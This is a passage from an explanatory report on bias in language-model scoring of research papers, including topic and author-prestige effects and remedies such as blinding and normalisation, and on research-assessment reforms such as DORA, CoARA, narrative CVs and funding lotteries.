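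### Which topics do AI judges favour?

Bias between topics is harder to prove than bias about wording. Although a researcher can reword an abstract without changing the quality of the study, they can't do the same with its topic, for example by turning a study of viruses into a survey of nurses. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing two models.

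He took 73,489 articles from 15 large health and life science journals and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B score each one five times. He then split the articles at the median score and looked for words that were more common in one half than the other, correcting for the large number of words tested. The table gives some results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Word in the title or abstract | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
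|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |

Studies of viruses, genes and cells tended to score well, and studies of patients, students and survey responses tended to score badly. Some of this could come from differences between journals, since *Viruses* may be more selective than *Healthcare*. But similar patterns appeared within journals. In six of the 15, for example, articles that mentioned patients were more common in the lower-scoring half.

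This still doesn't prove bias, because experts may agree with the model. An earlier analysis of 122,331 articles from REF 2021, which Thelwall cites, found that experts also gave lower scores to education research and qualitative research. He says that whether the experts were prejudiced is perhaps a philosophical question.

Comparing the two models gives stronger evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma to research on machine learning and randomised trials. If both models' scores tracked the correct ones, no topic would do better with one model than with the other, so Thelwall concludes that at least one of them is biased. Each model also favoured somewhat different topics when given the full text instead of the abstract.

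GPT-OSS-120B's wider spread of scores could explain only some of these differences. Its journal averages ranged from 2.21 to 2.69, compared with 2.46 to 2.84 for Gemma, which would by itself give topics that both models score highly a bigger lead with GPT-OSS-120B. But it can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively high scores to articles containing the word "prevalence", which Gemma tended to score low. The conclusion therefore holds, although it doesn't show which model is biased or by how much.

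To measure how much an AI judge favours a topic, researchers would need expert scores for the same articles. Suppose the AI scores virus studies 0.6 standard deviations above surveys, and experts score them 0.4 above. The other 0.2 is a preference the experts don't share. Several experts would have to score each article, because noise in a single expert's scores would increase their standard deviation and make the experts' gap look too small.

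Two studies come close to this design. Thelwall describes work on clinical medicine in which ChatGPT 4o-mini scored theoretical biology, such as genetics, higher than studies of patients, relative to departmental REF averages. Li and colleagues compared AI and human ratings of about 300 papers for the ICLR 2025 conference across some 21 research areas. The AI ratings were often most inflated for machine learning systems, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI (which combines neural networks with symbolic logic). The gap between AI and human ratings was smaller, or varied more between models, for neuroscience, reinforcement learning, and AI safety and fairness. Each area had only around 14 papers, so these differences are suggestive at best.

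### Does the author's name or university matter?

Researchers can test for bias towards particular authors by changing the name on a paper and nothing else. If the score changes, the name caused it. Economists have long used this method to study hiring, by sending employers identical CVs under different names.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, applied the method to ten articles from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They labelled the articles with 40 invented names and four real universities, two famous (Harvard and Stanford) and two little-known public ones in the same states. GPT-4o-mini gave 402,500 responses as an editor and as a reviewer.

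Papers from the less prestigious universities received quality scores 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The share of recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant increase. The average effects of gender and race on every outcome were 0.3% or less, but women did worse relative to men at the little-known universities than at the famous ones. Few of the ten papers were close to rejection because a leading journal had already published them all. Howell and colleagues expect the effect of prestige to be at least as large for weaker submissions.

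*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. It compared the ratings each paper received when attributed to eight highly ranked universities with those it received when attributed to eight lower-ranked ones. The table gives results for four of the models on accepted papers.

| Model | Higher rating with the highly ranked university | Higher rating with the lower-ranked university | Same rating |
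|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |

Most comparisons were ties, but when the rating changed, the change usually favoured the highly ranked university. One review included the line, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." An author with 100 publications at top venues had an even clearer advantage over one with none. Some models favoured men and others favoured women.

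The whole-number ratings also hid some of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it gives one. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities, Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons, compared with 4.3% for the ratings it actually gave. An organiser who sees only final ratings could therefore miss a small, consistent preference. This preference would matter more if the organiser averaged many runs, because averaging reveals differences too small to change most individual ratings.

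*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) found that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated the same economics papers higher when they carried the names of leading male economists or elite institutions than when they were anonymous.

Other experiments found no clear effect of author affiliation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) tested five open models on 200 articles and found no significant effect for any of them, though two came close. Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 165 ICLR papers. One model's average scores were 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none, and the other's varied just as little.

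This is less reassuring than it seems. The obscure universities in Alharbi's study were fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations. The models also hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones, and a judge that gives nearly every paper the same score will appear fair to every group of authors. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, whereas the models gave both groups about 7 when they read the text alone.

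Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three current ones: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. He asked them to rate the writing from 0 to 10 in four of his own texts, none of which were research papers. He changed only a name in the filename, as in "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Chen".

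On average, "Chen" scored the same as "Sergey" with the OpenAI model and 0.05 points lower with the other two models. The differences were larger for single texts. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an exam answer and 0.35 points less for part of a popular book. Popov repeated the exercise with 90 AI-written texts and again found effects that depended on the text.

An individual applicant could lose points because of a name even if the group lost almost nothing on average. Popov's figures are averages over 152 runs, so the effect on a particular text is not random variation that more runs would remove. An organiser who checked only the average for each group of authors would wrongly conclude that the name hardly matters.

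### Is using an author's reputation always a bias?

In real submissions, an author's university may be evidence of the work's quality. A well-equipped laboratory may have checked its results more carefully than the paper can show, so an editor who considers the university might predict quality better on average. Howell and colleagues reply that the papers in their experiment were identical, so the university provided no information about their quality.

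Their experiment shows that the affiliation caused the lower score, but not whether an AI judge that used affiliations would be less accurate across real submissions, where a paper's quality may be related to its authors' university. To find out, researchers could have experts score real papers without seeing the affiliations, then check whether AI scores match the experts' scores better with affiliations or without them.

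Even if including the names of authors and universities improved accuracy, there would be good reasons to leave them out. A careful researcher at a little-known university would lose points because colleagues' papers were weaker on average. Famous universities' advantage would also grow, since higher scores bring more grants and better equipment. And if a hiring committee or funder already considers an author's CV, letting past success affect a score meant for the paper would count that success twice.

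### How do human reviewers compare?

Human reviewers can respond to reputation far more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, who invited 3,300 potential reviewers to assess a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection in 22.6% of cases when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the junior author's. The contrast is extreme because few authors have a Nobel prize.

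The transplantation study cites an experiment on ordinary differences in prestige, in which a better affiliation changed GPT-3.5's acceptance rates by 1.7%, compared with 12.5% in earlier research on human reviewers. These figures come from different papers and settings, and Howell and colleagues rightly say that a proper comparison needs people and models to judge the same submissions. Still, nothing in the experiments so far suggests that prestige influences AI judges more than it influences people.

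Human reviewers' other biases are less uniform. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines reviewers' bias against language technology papers that study languages other than English. This bias concerns a paper's subject, not its author, so it could affect even an author from a famous university.

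An AI judge that is less biased than a typical human reviewer may therefore still do more harm if it judges everyone. An author whom one reviewer treats unfairly may find a fairer one at the next journal. Thelwall argues that using a single model for all decisions would probably produce a stronger overall bias than using a range of experts whose biases differ. If a national assessment relied on a model that underrates survey research, universities might hire fewer people who do it, and those already employed might change topic. He adds that many other pressures influence what researchers study, so the effect could be modest.

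### Do AI reviewers recognise new ideas?

Research on whether AI judges reward novelty is less direct. King and Worthington list failure to recognise novelty among the known concerns about AI reviewers, citing a 2025 study by Shin and colleagues. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,400 AI conference papers in which human reviewers prioritised novelty and clarity, while language models put more weight on empirical rigour.

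In tests of 12 models, Li and colleagues found that nearly all devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did. For GPT-5.4 the difference was 15 percentage points. Several models devoted a larger share than humans to reproducibility, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. A model with this emphasis might favour a conventional study with complete documentation over an early report of a promising idea. However, these figures describe what reviewers wrote about, and a reviewer can take novelty into account in a score without discussing it at length.

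AI judges may be biased against unusual ideas. Thelwall cites research suggesting that language models may give higher scores to more predictable text, and a new idea is likely to make a text less predictable. However, the word "novel" appeared in 12.0% of the articles in GPT-OSS-120B's higher-scoring half and 6.1% of those in the lower half. The model may have given articles higher scores because the work was original or because their authors called it original. Rescoring the abstracts without the word would help to separate these explanations.

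A fuller test would compare AI scores with specialists' ratings of novelty for papers of similar rigour. Citations counted years later could serve as another standard, because highly novel papers are often cited late. But the model's training data would have to end before the papers appeared, or the model might score a breakthrough highly because it had learned that the paper became famous. Researchers testing the newest models would therefore have to wait years for the result.

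King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings among the well-known faults of peer review, so an AI judge that agrees with human experts may still be biased against new ideas.

### Can normalisation correct AI scores?

Thelwall and Kurt recommend field normalisation for ChatGPT's scores as well as for citations. It works less well for a score with a fixed maximum than for citation counts, which have no ceiling. If a field's average is 3.2 on the four-point scale, its best paper can have a normalised score of at most 4 ÷ 3.2 = 1.25, compared with 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 in a field that averages 2.5. Ranking papers within each field and comparing their ranks avoids the problem.

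Both methods assume that fields are equally good on average. Suppose AI scores average 3.2 in neuroscience and 2.5 in veterinary science, a gap of 0.7, while the real difference in quality is 0.3. The AI scores then overstate neuroscience's lead by 0.4. Normalisation removes the whole gap, which puts neuroscience at a disadvantage of 0.3. When the AI scores put the better field ahead, normalisation reduces the error only if the real difference is less than half the gap in the scores.

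Citation analysts make the same assumption, which is reasonable for many purposes. Nobody can say precisely how much better one field is than another, and a funder may want to support both. But a government could not use normalised scores to identify its strongest field, because normalisation makes the fields equal.

Evaluators could also normalise by topic, comparing surveys only with other surveys, for example. This would remove more of the bias that Thelwall found, but also any real difference in quality between topics. If survey research contained more weak studies, the correction would raise their scores. Authors would also have a reason to describe their work as belonging to a topic where other papers are weaker.

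### Blinding and better prompts

The evaluator can remove names, so normalisation isn't a sensible answer to bias about them. Howell and colleagues point out that an AI judge works only from the text it receives, so organisers can check that the text contains no names. They consider this more reliable than telling the model to be fair, which in other research has produced superficial or unstable improvements. Popov's results suggest that organisers should check filenames too.

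Removing names may not hide who wrote a paper. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although the published versions appeared after its training data ended. The training data probably included earlier drafts and press coverage. The model stopped identifying the authors only after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports that models can narrow down who is likely to have written a new paper from its title and abstract alone, and do so more efficiently than people.

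Alharbi also removed acknowledgments and reference lists, because authors often cite themselves. But without the references, a reviewer can't check whether a paper properly credits earlier work. A model that can name a paper's author when asked may not use that knowledge when it scores the paper, so recognition doesn't prove bias. To test for bias, researchers could reword papers that the model recognises to disguise them, then compare the scores before and after. Doing the same with papers it doesn't recognise would control for the effect of the rewording.

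Prompts offer a remedy that citation counts cannot because, as Thelwall notes, evaluators can adapt them to the goals of an assessment. A funder of agricultural research in Kenya, for instance, could prompt an AI judge to weight benefits to local farmers as heavily as international influence. Some small-scale evidence supports the general idea. In a study of conflicting areas of sociology that Thelwall cites, prompts that were not neutral between schools of thought biased the scores.

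That result shows that a prompt can change what a model scores highly, which is both a risk and an opportunity. It doesn't show that the model can tell a useful Kenyan farming project from one that merely mentions farmers. The funder could test this by asking Kenyan specialists to rank past applications by local value and checking whether the new prompt brings the AI ranking closer to theirs.

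## What did the reforms of research assessment change?

Most of the evidence on research assessment reform concerns whether organisations have signed declarations or rewritten their rules. An organisation can sign a declaration without rewriting its rules, and can do both without changing its decisions. A 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supports reform but notes that there is less evidence on whether the new methods work. It recommends that governments fund pilots and study their effects, including unintended ones.

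### What each reform asked for

DORA is a public pledge whose central recommendation is that nobody should use a journal's Impact Factor, or any similar number, as a "surrogate measure" of the quality of a single article, or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. According to CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology, the declaration has 18 recommendations for different kinds of organisation. One is that universities should state their criteria for hiring and promotion, and make clear that a paper's content matters much more than the journal it appeared in.

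Signing DORA is voluntary, and DORA cannot enforce the pledge, but some funders have added pressure. According to CESAER, the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, announced that from 2021 it would increasingly require the organisations it funds to follow DORA's principles. UKRI signed DORA in 2020. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) quotes advice encouraging REF panel members to challenge inappropriate reliance on Impact Factors and conference rankings.

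*The Metric Tide*, a review led by James Wilsdon, compared a range of indicators with the scores that REF panels had given to individual outputs in 2014. The results differed too much for indicators to replace the panels, and the indicators covered the arts and humanities poorly. The review advised the UK's funding bodies to use indicators to inform expert judgement. The funding bodies kept their panels in 2021, so the review helped to preserve an existing practice more than it changed one.

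CoARA asks more of its members than DORA does. Organisations that sign its July 2022 agreement accept ten commitments and promise to draw up an action plan. The second commitment makes expert review central, supported by "responsible use of quantitative indicators". The fourth is to avoid using rankings of universities and other research organisations in research assessment.

China's reform came from the government. Since the 1990s the country had evaluated research largely by the Impact Factor and by the number of papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), now part of Clarivate's Web of Science. In February 2020 the science and education ministries issued two documents against what critics called "SCI worship". In ten principles, the education ministry discouraged universities from using SCI indicators as a direct basis for assessment, according to HKUST Library's *China Sets Off for New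 Evaluation Systems Outside of SCI*. It also told universities to stop paying bonuses that depended directly on such indicators. Zhang and Sivertsen (2020) report that the reform also aimed for a third of all publications to go to Chinese journals. According to their *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, the government left universities and research institutes to work out the details.

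The Netherlands lowered the stakes of research assessment by using evaluations that produce advice and do not directly affect a unit's funding. Every six years, a panel of experts evaluates each Dutch research unit under a national protocol, which the universities, the research council NWO and the national academy KNAW first adopted in 2003. The unit writes an account of its own work and discusses it with the panel in person. Leiden Madtrics' *Research evaluation in context 2* explains that the panel judges each unit against the unit's own aims.

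VSNU (now Universities of the Netherlands), NWO and KNAW published the *Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021-2027* in 2020 and the edition for 2027–2033 in March 2026. The new edition keeps the same approach, according to Upstream's *Research evaluation in the Netherlands to embrace open research information*. Units can still support their accounts with indicators, but should now take the data from open sources such as OpenAlex where possible. Outsiders can check these indicators much more easily than ones based on commercial databases like Web of Science.

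### Signatures and written policies

More than 800 organisations had signed CoARA's agreement by January 2026, according to *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* (2026). Balboa and colleagues report that one of CoARA's working groups found that 70% of universities were looking to balance qualitative assessment and metrics. That figure measures intentions rather than changes in practice. DORA's strategic plan, quoted by Social Science Space, describes a pressing need to turn commitment on paper into "meaningful change on the ground".

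The broadest study of written rules is *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, by Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues (2025). They collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries, recorded which of 30 criteria each policy mentioned, and weighted the results by each country's number of researchers.

Quantitative measures of research output remain common: 92% of the policies used at least one, while 77% used at least one qualitative measure. About 62% mentioned the number of publications, 43% mentioned whether recognised databases index the journals, and 27% mentioned citations. About 53% mentioned the effect of research on society. Most (72%) included detailed application or evaluation forms with points-based systems.

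| Policies that use | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative measures of research output | 84% | 95% |
| Qualitative measures of research output | 83% | 61% |

Policies varied so much within each group that neither difference between North and South was statistically significant by the usual test. The contrast was clearer within the Global North, where 89% of universities' own policies used qualitative measures, compared with 34% of national policies. A university that wants to reform its promotion criteria may therefore work under national rules that still emphasise counts.

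These figures can't show whether DORA or CoARA made a difference. Lim and colleagues studied policies at one point in time, so they did not measure a trend. They also studied documents rather than decisions, and a promotion committee can follow a policy that mentions societal impact while giving that impact almost no weight. A better test would check whether the Impact Factors of candidates' journals predict promotion less well after a university signs DORA than before, and whether the drop is larger than at universities that did not sign. Even then, universities that sign may already have been moving away from metrics. Nobody appears to have published a large test of this kind.

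### Chinese research after 2020

The early signs in China were discouraging. *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, a 2022 study in the journal *Minerva*, found that 16 provincial science departments had issued documents in response to the ministries. Times Higher Education's *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'* reported that these documents repeated the new priorities but proposed no alternative to the SCI. The researchers suggested changes to incentives that the ministries themselves controlled. The education ministry could reduce the weight of citations in Double First Class, its programme for building elite universities, and the science ministry could give Chinese publications the same weight as international ones in grant decisions.

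China's research output has continued to grow. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese publications in the database Scopus in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. It describes this as a 54% increase, but its counts imply 117%. Papers with no foreign co-author rose from 77% to 82% of the total. The field-normalised citation score of these papers also rose, from 0.85 to 1.01, where 1 is the world average.

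These figures rule out a large fall in publishing after the government stopped encouraging universities to reward it, but they do not show that the reform failed. China might have published even more without the reform, and research spending, the number of researchers and the number of journals in Scopus can all affect the total. The citation score is no better as a test, because the ministries wanted universities to rely less on numbers of that kind. The data also do not show whether authors now send a third of their papers to Chinese journals, because a paper with only Chinese authors may appear in a foreign journal.

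### Narrative CVs

A narrative CV replaces the list of publications, grants and prizes with a structured account of the researcher's contributions, including teaching, mentoring and work outside universities. Funders in the UK, Ireland, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg have tried versions of it. The Dutch version allows at most ten outputs. Upstream explains that applicants must say why each output matters and may support their case with indicators for that output.

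Luxembourg's National Research Fund (FNR) has surveyed users of the format every year since introducing it in 2021. The share of applicants with a positive view rose from 48% in 2021 to 64% in 2023. The rise may partly reflect who replied, since the applicants' response rate fell from around 55% to 28%. Around two thirds to three quarters of reviewers found the narratives useful.

In 2023, 75% of surveyed applicants said that a narrative CV took longer to write than a traditional one, and most of these said it took over 20% longer. About 54% had received little or no help with writing it, while about 20% had received a lot, so some of the differences between narratives may come from coaching.

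Roughly 70% of reviewers looked online to verify what applicants had written, mostly their publications, education and career history. Checking is sensible because applicants can exaggerate, but it also means that many reviewers see the publication list anyway, and a funder cannot assume they ignore it.

The FNR says that little is known about how narrative CVs affect funding decisions. Researchers are now analysing 1,211 narratives from 965 applications to see whether what applicants emphasise is related to their success. But the analysis can't show whom the same reviewers would have funded on the basis of traditional CVs.

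A trial at the University of Cambridge can come closer to answering that question. In real competitions for postdoctoral jobs in science and engineering, each applicant submits both kinds of CV. Panel members rank the applicants using one kind, which the researchers assign at random, and then again using both. Because the applicants are the same, a difference between the rankings can't be due to who applied.

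Ciampi, Ioppolo and colleagues, in *The effects of Narrative CVs in postdoctoral recruitment*, reported early results from 13 competitions. Of the 17 panel members whose answers they report, 11 said the narrative CV had not changed their ranking, three said it had changed it marginally and three said it had changed it. Women ranked lower with narrative CVs than with standard ones. Interviews also suggested that the format favoured people from the UK and Europe, because it rewards good written English and because international applicants had less support.

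By November 2025 the trial covered 16 competitions, 184 applicants and 594 ranks (Ciampi, 2025, *Rethinking Academic Recruitment*). Panel members still felt that the narratives had limited effects on shortlisting. They said technical skills mattered most at that stage, and the University of Cambridge team notes that these are hard to show clearly in the narrative format. The researchers have cut their target from 40 competitions to 25, so they may not be able to measure small effects. The results also come from one university and one type of job. A narrative could matter more in a grant application, where reviewers care about more than whether someone can run a particular experiment.

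Few other studies have a control group. CoARA's *Narrative CV* (2026) lists more than a dozen evaluations, including a Swiss one that surveyed 8,099 applicants and 5,889 external reviewers, and notes that most examine the format as funders introduced it. CoARA adds that funders adopted most current methods without testing them either. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands stronger evidence for the new CV than for the old one, but it is no reason to expect the new CV to lead to better funding decisions.

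### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from these at random. Supporters argue that experts can recognise weak proposals but waste time trying to rank good ones. The low agreement between UKRI's reviewers supports this argument. One aim in CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026) is to relieve reviewers who are tired and frustrated by distinctions they can't make.

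The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its small grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The number of applications per round has risen by about 70%, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Applicants and winners have also become more diverse. After the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage increased their share of applications from 13% to 19% and their share of awards from 11% to 17%.

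Most of that increase in awards came from a rise in the group's share of applications. Before the lottery, the group's share of awards was 85% of its share of applications (11 ÷ 13). If this ratio had stayed the same, the rise in applications would have taken its share of awards to 16% (0.85 × 19), one point below the actual figure. The lottery may still have contributed to that rise if people applied because they expected a fairer chance. But the Academy had no comparison group, so something else may have attracted them.

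If the number of grants stayed the same, a 70% rise in applications would also cut the average chance of success by about 41%. The experts no longer have to rank the best proposals, but they must check many more against the threshold.

The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has published a more detailed analysis of a lottery with a smaller role. Its scheme, which began in 2023, funds the highest-rated proposals without a draw and enters only those in the next tier into the lottery. NERC (2025) compared four rounds of this scheme with four rounds of earlier schemes, with about 605 applicants in each set. It also calculated what other draws from the same pool would have produced. The table shows the gaps in award rates in percentage points.

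| Group with the higher award rate | Gap with a typical draw | Gap with the actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 4 | 2 |
| White applicants, compared with those of other ethnicities | 12 | 9 |
| Applicants without a declared disability, compared with those with one | 8 | 7 |

The gap between white applicants and others was about 16 points under the earlier schemes. It fell by seven points under the new scheme, but about three of those came from chance in the draw. All three gaps shrank, though none of the changes was statistically significant. If the new scheme had made no difference, there would still have been a one in eight chance of all three gaps shrinking.

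Only about 60 applicants under the new scheme were from ethnic minorities, and about one in ten of them won a grant. With so few applicants, chance alone would typically move their award rate by about four percentage points, which makes firmer conclusions difficult.

NERC found that even a larger lottery, drawing from all fundable proposals, could have done little to narrow the gaps, because a lottery can't correct bias in the ratings that determine which proposals enter it. NERC still thinks the method is worthwhile, since it costs little and spares panels from ranking proposals near the cut-off.

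A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, held a lottery among applicants who sent a summary of at most 1,500 characters, and only the winners went on to expert review. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). A relative increase of that size would turn a 10% chance into about 12%. The study compared results before and after the change, so it can't rule out other causes. The cost savings are easier to explain, because people who lose the draw never write a full proposal.

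These studies mostly concern who applies and who wins, but the consultancy Technopolis also examined the research when it evaluated the 1000 Ideas programme for the Austrian Science Fund. The programme gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects. It removes applicants' names, has its scientific board and then an international jury screen the proposals, and makes the final selection partly by lot. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that, compared with ordinary grants, applicants' success depended less on how often their earlier work had been cited and was more strongly associated with interdisciplinary and novel publications. Funded projects also varied more in how often they were later cited, and about a quarter of grant holders said that their projects had failed to meet their original aims.

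Vingre attributes the change in what the fund supports to the lottery, but the other features of the programme may matter at least as much. Removing names makes it harder to favour well-cited applicants, and a call for risky ideas attracts unusual proposals. A random draw can only remove a prejudice against novelty, so any preference for novelty must come from the applicants or the screening. The failures are also hard to interpret. A programme for risky research should have some, and grant holders said that many failed projects led to new methods or collaborations, but a failure rate of a quarter could also mean that the fund chose badly.

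None of this shows whether lotteries fund better or worse research than panels do. Margot Finn, a vice-president of the British Academy, says that three years was too short to judge the research, and the trial now runs until 2028. A New Zealand funder has used a lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compares 88 researchers who won or lost that lottery, which measures how a grant affects a researcher. To compare lotteries with panels, a funder would have to assign similar funding calls at random to one method or the other, and would need many calls because the success of research varies so much.

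### The dispute over returning to expert review

Critics of the reforms can point to this uncertainty. Reformers asked organisations to replace indicators with expert review, but the faults of expert review are just as well known. Daraio and colleagues argue that expert review and narratives can suffer from the same arbitrariness and vagueness that people criticise in indicators. They also complain that reform initiatives seldom define what an evaluation should assess, and that DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and CoARA offer no concrete tools for using indicators well. Since 2021, DORA has run a project to develop practical tools, which partly answers the last complaint.

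Adding new kinds of output to an assessment may also repeat the old problems. If universities reward researchers for every dataset they upload, some will upload many poor ones. Daraio and colleagues think it could help to limit the number of outputs, as the REF and the Dutch CV already do, but warn that a badly designed limit might disadvantage junior researchers.

Another objection is that metrics protect outsiders. A candidate from an unknown university can show a sceptical committee that other researchers cite her work. If the committee sets citations aside, it may rely more on recommendations from people it knows. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that metrics appeal partly because people believe they limit favouritism. But they argue that citations also reflect social networks, since researchers tend to cite people they know of, and that openness about criteria and procedures protects candidates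 better than apparent objectivity.

Both points have merit, but the reply doesn't remove the worry about favouritism. One friendship matters far more in a committee with a handful of members than in a citation count to which thousands of authors may contribute. In the experiment with the finance paper, reviewers were much harsher when it carried an unknown author's name than when it carried a Nobel laureate's, which shows how much reputation can influence experts. The early Cambridge results suggest that narratives may also favour insiders. Still, none of these studies measures whether favouritism increased at an organisation that gave up metrics.

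Balboa and colleagues answer the critics by saying that CoARA never proposed to abolish indicators, and that many people read only the first half of its second commitment. They admit that expert review has problems of quality, consistency and fairness. But they defend its central place because researchers control it, whereas commercial companies own the main citation databases and don't fully explain how they compile them. This argument is weaker now that evaluators can use open databases, as the new Dutch protocol recommends. An indicator based on open data is easier to check, but it doesn't measure quality any better.

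The two sides are close on the main practical question. Balboa and colleagues reproduce a diagram from a Norwegian guide that recommends expert review for individuals and bibliometrics for large groups. The guide's diagram is adapted from one by Wolfgang Glänzel, one of the critics. Their remaining disagreements are mainly about whether indicators for large groups will spread to decisions about individuals, and about how much expert review is feasible.

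Finding enough reviewer time is a serious problem for the reformers. In *Can national research assessment systems survive the AI storm?*, Rushforth, Wouters and Waltman support reform but warn that calls for more expert review may increase the pressure on already overworked reviewers. The OECD recommends evaluating research only when there is a clear purpose, which would free some of the reviewers' time.

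*COARA will not save science from the tyranny of administrative evaluation* (2024) questions why governments and funders evaluate researchers so much. It argues that CoARA accepts constant evaluation as good for science and only changes its "technology" from counting to expert review. The objection is useful because even a kinder method can create harmful pressure if someone's job depends on every result. It is weaker for grants and posts, where someone has to choose between applicants, although a lottery can reduce how finely they must distinguish between them.

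### Which instruments changed behaviour?

Pledges have changed what organisations say and, in some cases, their forms and written criteria. The evidence that they changed decisions is much weaker. This may be partly because nobody has looked closely enough, but pledges are also unlikely to change decisions when departments can ignore them without penalty and universities that sign DORA still compete for students and money in rankings that use citations.

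There is clearer evidence that rules affecting money or jobs change behaviour, although the best of it comes from policies that reformers dislike. Australian researchers published more when funding depended on publication counts, and Italian professors cited themselves more when promotion depended on citations. Changing such a rule should therefore change behaviour again. This fits the British Academy's experience, as many more people applied after it changed how it chose winners. China's experience shows that a new rule has to change the incentives people face. Its ministries told universities to stop relying on SCI papers, but the ministries' own elite university programme still gave weight to citations.

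Data providers can change a score directly. When Clarivate withholds a journal's Impact Factor, the journal loses the benefit of its inflated citations whether or not its editors agree. Withholding the score may also change behaviour. Wolters Kluwer dropped its surgery journals' citation requirement soon after Clarivate's hold, though the press coverage may have had as much influence. But policing journals does not stop a hiring committee from ranking candidates by the Impact Factors that remain. Nandita Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, told *China Science Daily* in July 2026 that the most effective way to fight paper mills is to change how institutions evaluate research and remove the wrong incentives. Clarivate has an interest in placing the responsibility elsewhere, but the Italian and Australian evidence supports Quaderi's point.

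Lower stakes should reduce gaming because there is less to gain from it. Rushforth and colleagues argue that the Dutch protocol has this advantage over the REF, and that units which must discuss their work with a panel face to face would find it hard to hand the task to an AI system. They compare the two using plausible scenarios and do not measure gaming in either country. Low stakes may also make the rules easier to neglect. Van Drooge found that evaluations under the previous edition of the protocol did not always follow it, though the process still gave units a chance to reflect on their aims. The Dutch protocol lowers the stakes only for research units, and the people who work in them still compete for NWO grants, where a reviewer's opinion can decide whether they keep their jobs.

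## Which reform principles carry over to AI judges?

The best-known guide to using indicators responsibly is the Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks, Paul Wouters, Ludo Waltman, Sarah de Rijcke and Ismael Rafols published in *Nature* in 2015. They had citation counts in mind, but Thelwall concludes that all ten of their principles also apply to scores from language models. He adds two more, on cost and copyright. In shortened form, the twelve are:

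1. Use numbers to support expert judgement.
2. Judge research against the aims of the institution, group or researcher.
3. Protect excellent research of local relevance.
4. Keep data and methods open, transparent and simple.
5. Let the people assessed check the data and the analysis.
6. Allow for differences between fields.
7. Base the assessment of individuals on a qualitative judgement of all their work.
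8. Avoid false precision.
9. Consider how the assessment will change behaviour.
10. Review the indicators regularly and update them.
11. Weigh the costs of each method against its benefits.
12. Comply with copyright law.

Several of these principles need little adaptation. For example, organisers can write an institution's aims into a prompt and compare each paper with others in its field. The principle about individuals may matter even more than it did for citations. Thelwall thinks AI scores are currently more of a threat than a benefit in hiring, because a committee may take a single score seriously when only its place in a ranking is meaningful. If 250 people apply for a post, he can imagine an AI system giving a second opinion after experts have sifted the CVs, or doing a first sift that experts then check. But it isn't clear that models can judge CVs at all.

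DORA's central rule against judging researchers by the Impact Factor or any similar number also carries over. Thelwall points out that someone could rank journals by the average AI score of their articles instead. Such a ranking could use the latest year's articles, and it might be fairer to journals whose citations the databases miss. But a researcher's paper could still differ greatly from the journal's average. DORA and CoARA's agreement both predate ChatGPT, but DORA's rule already gives its signatories a reason not to judge people by such a ranking.

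### What can organisers publish?

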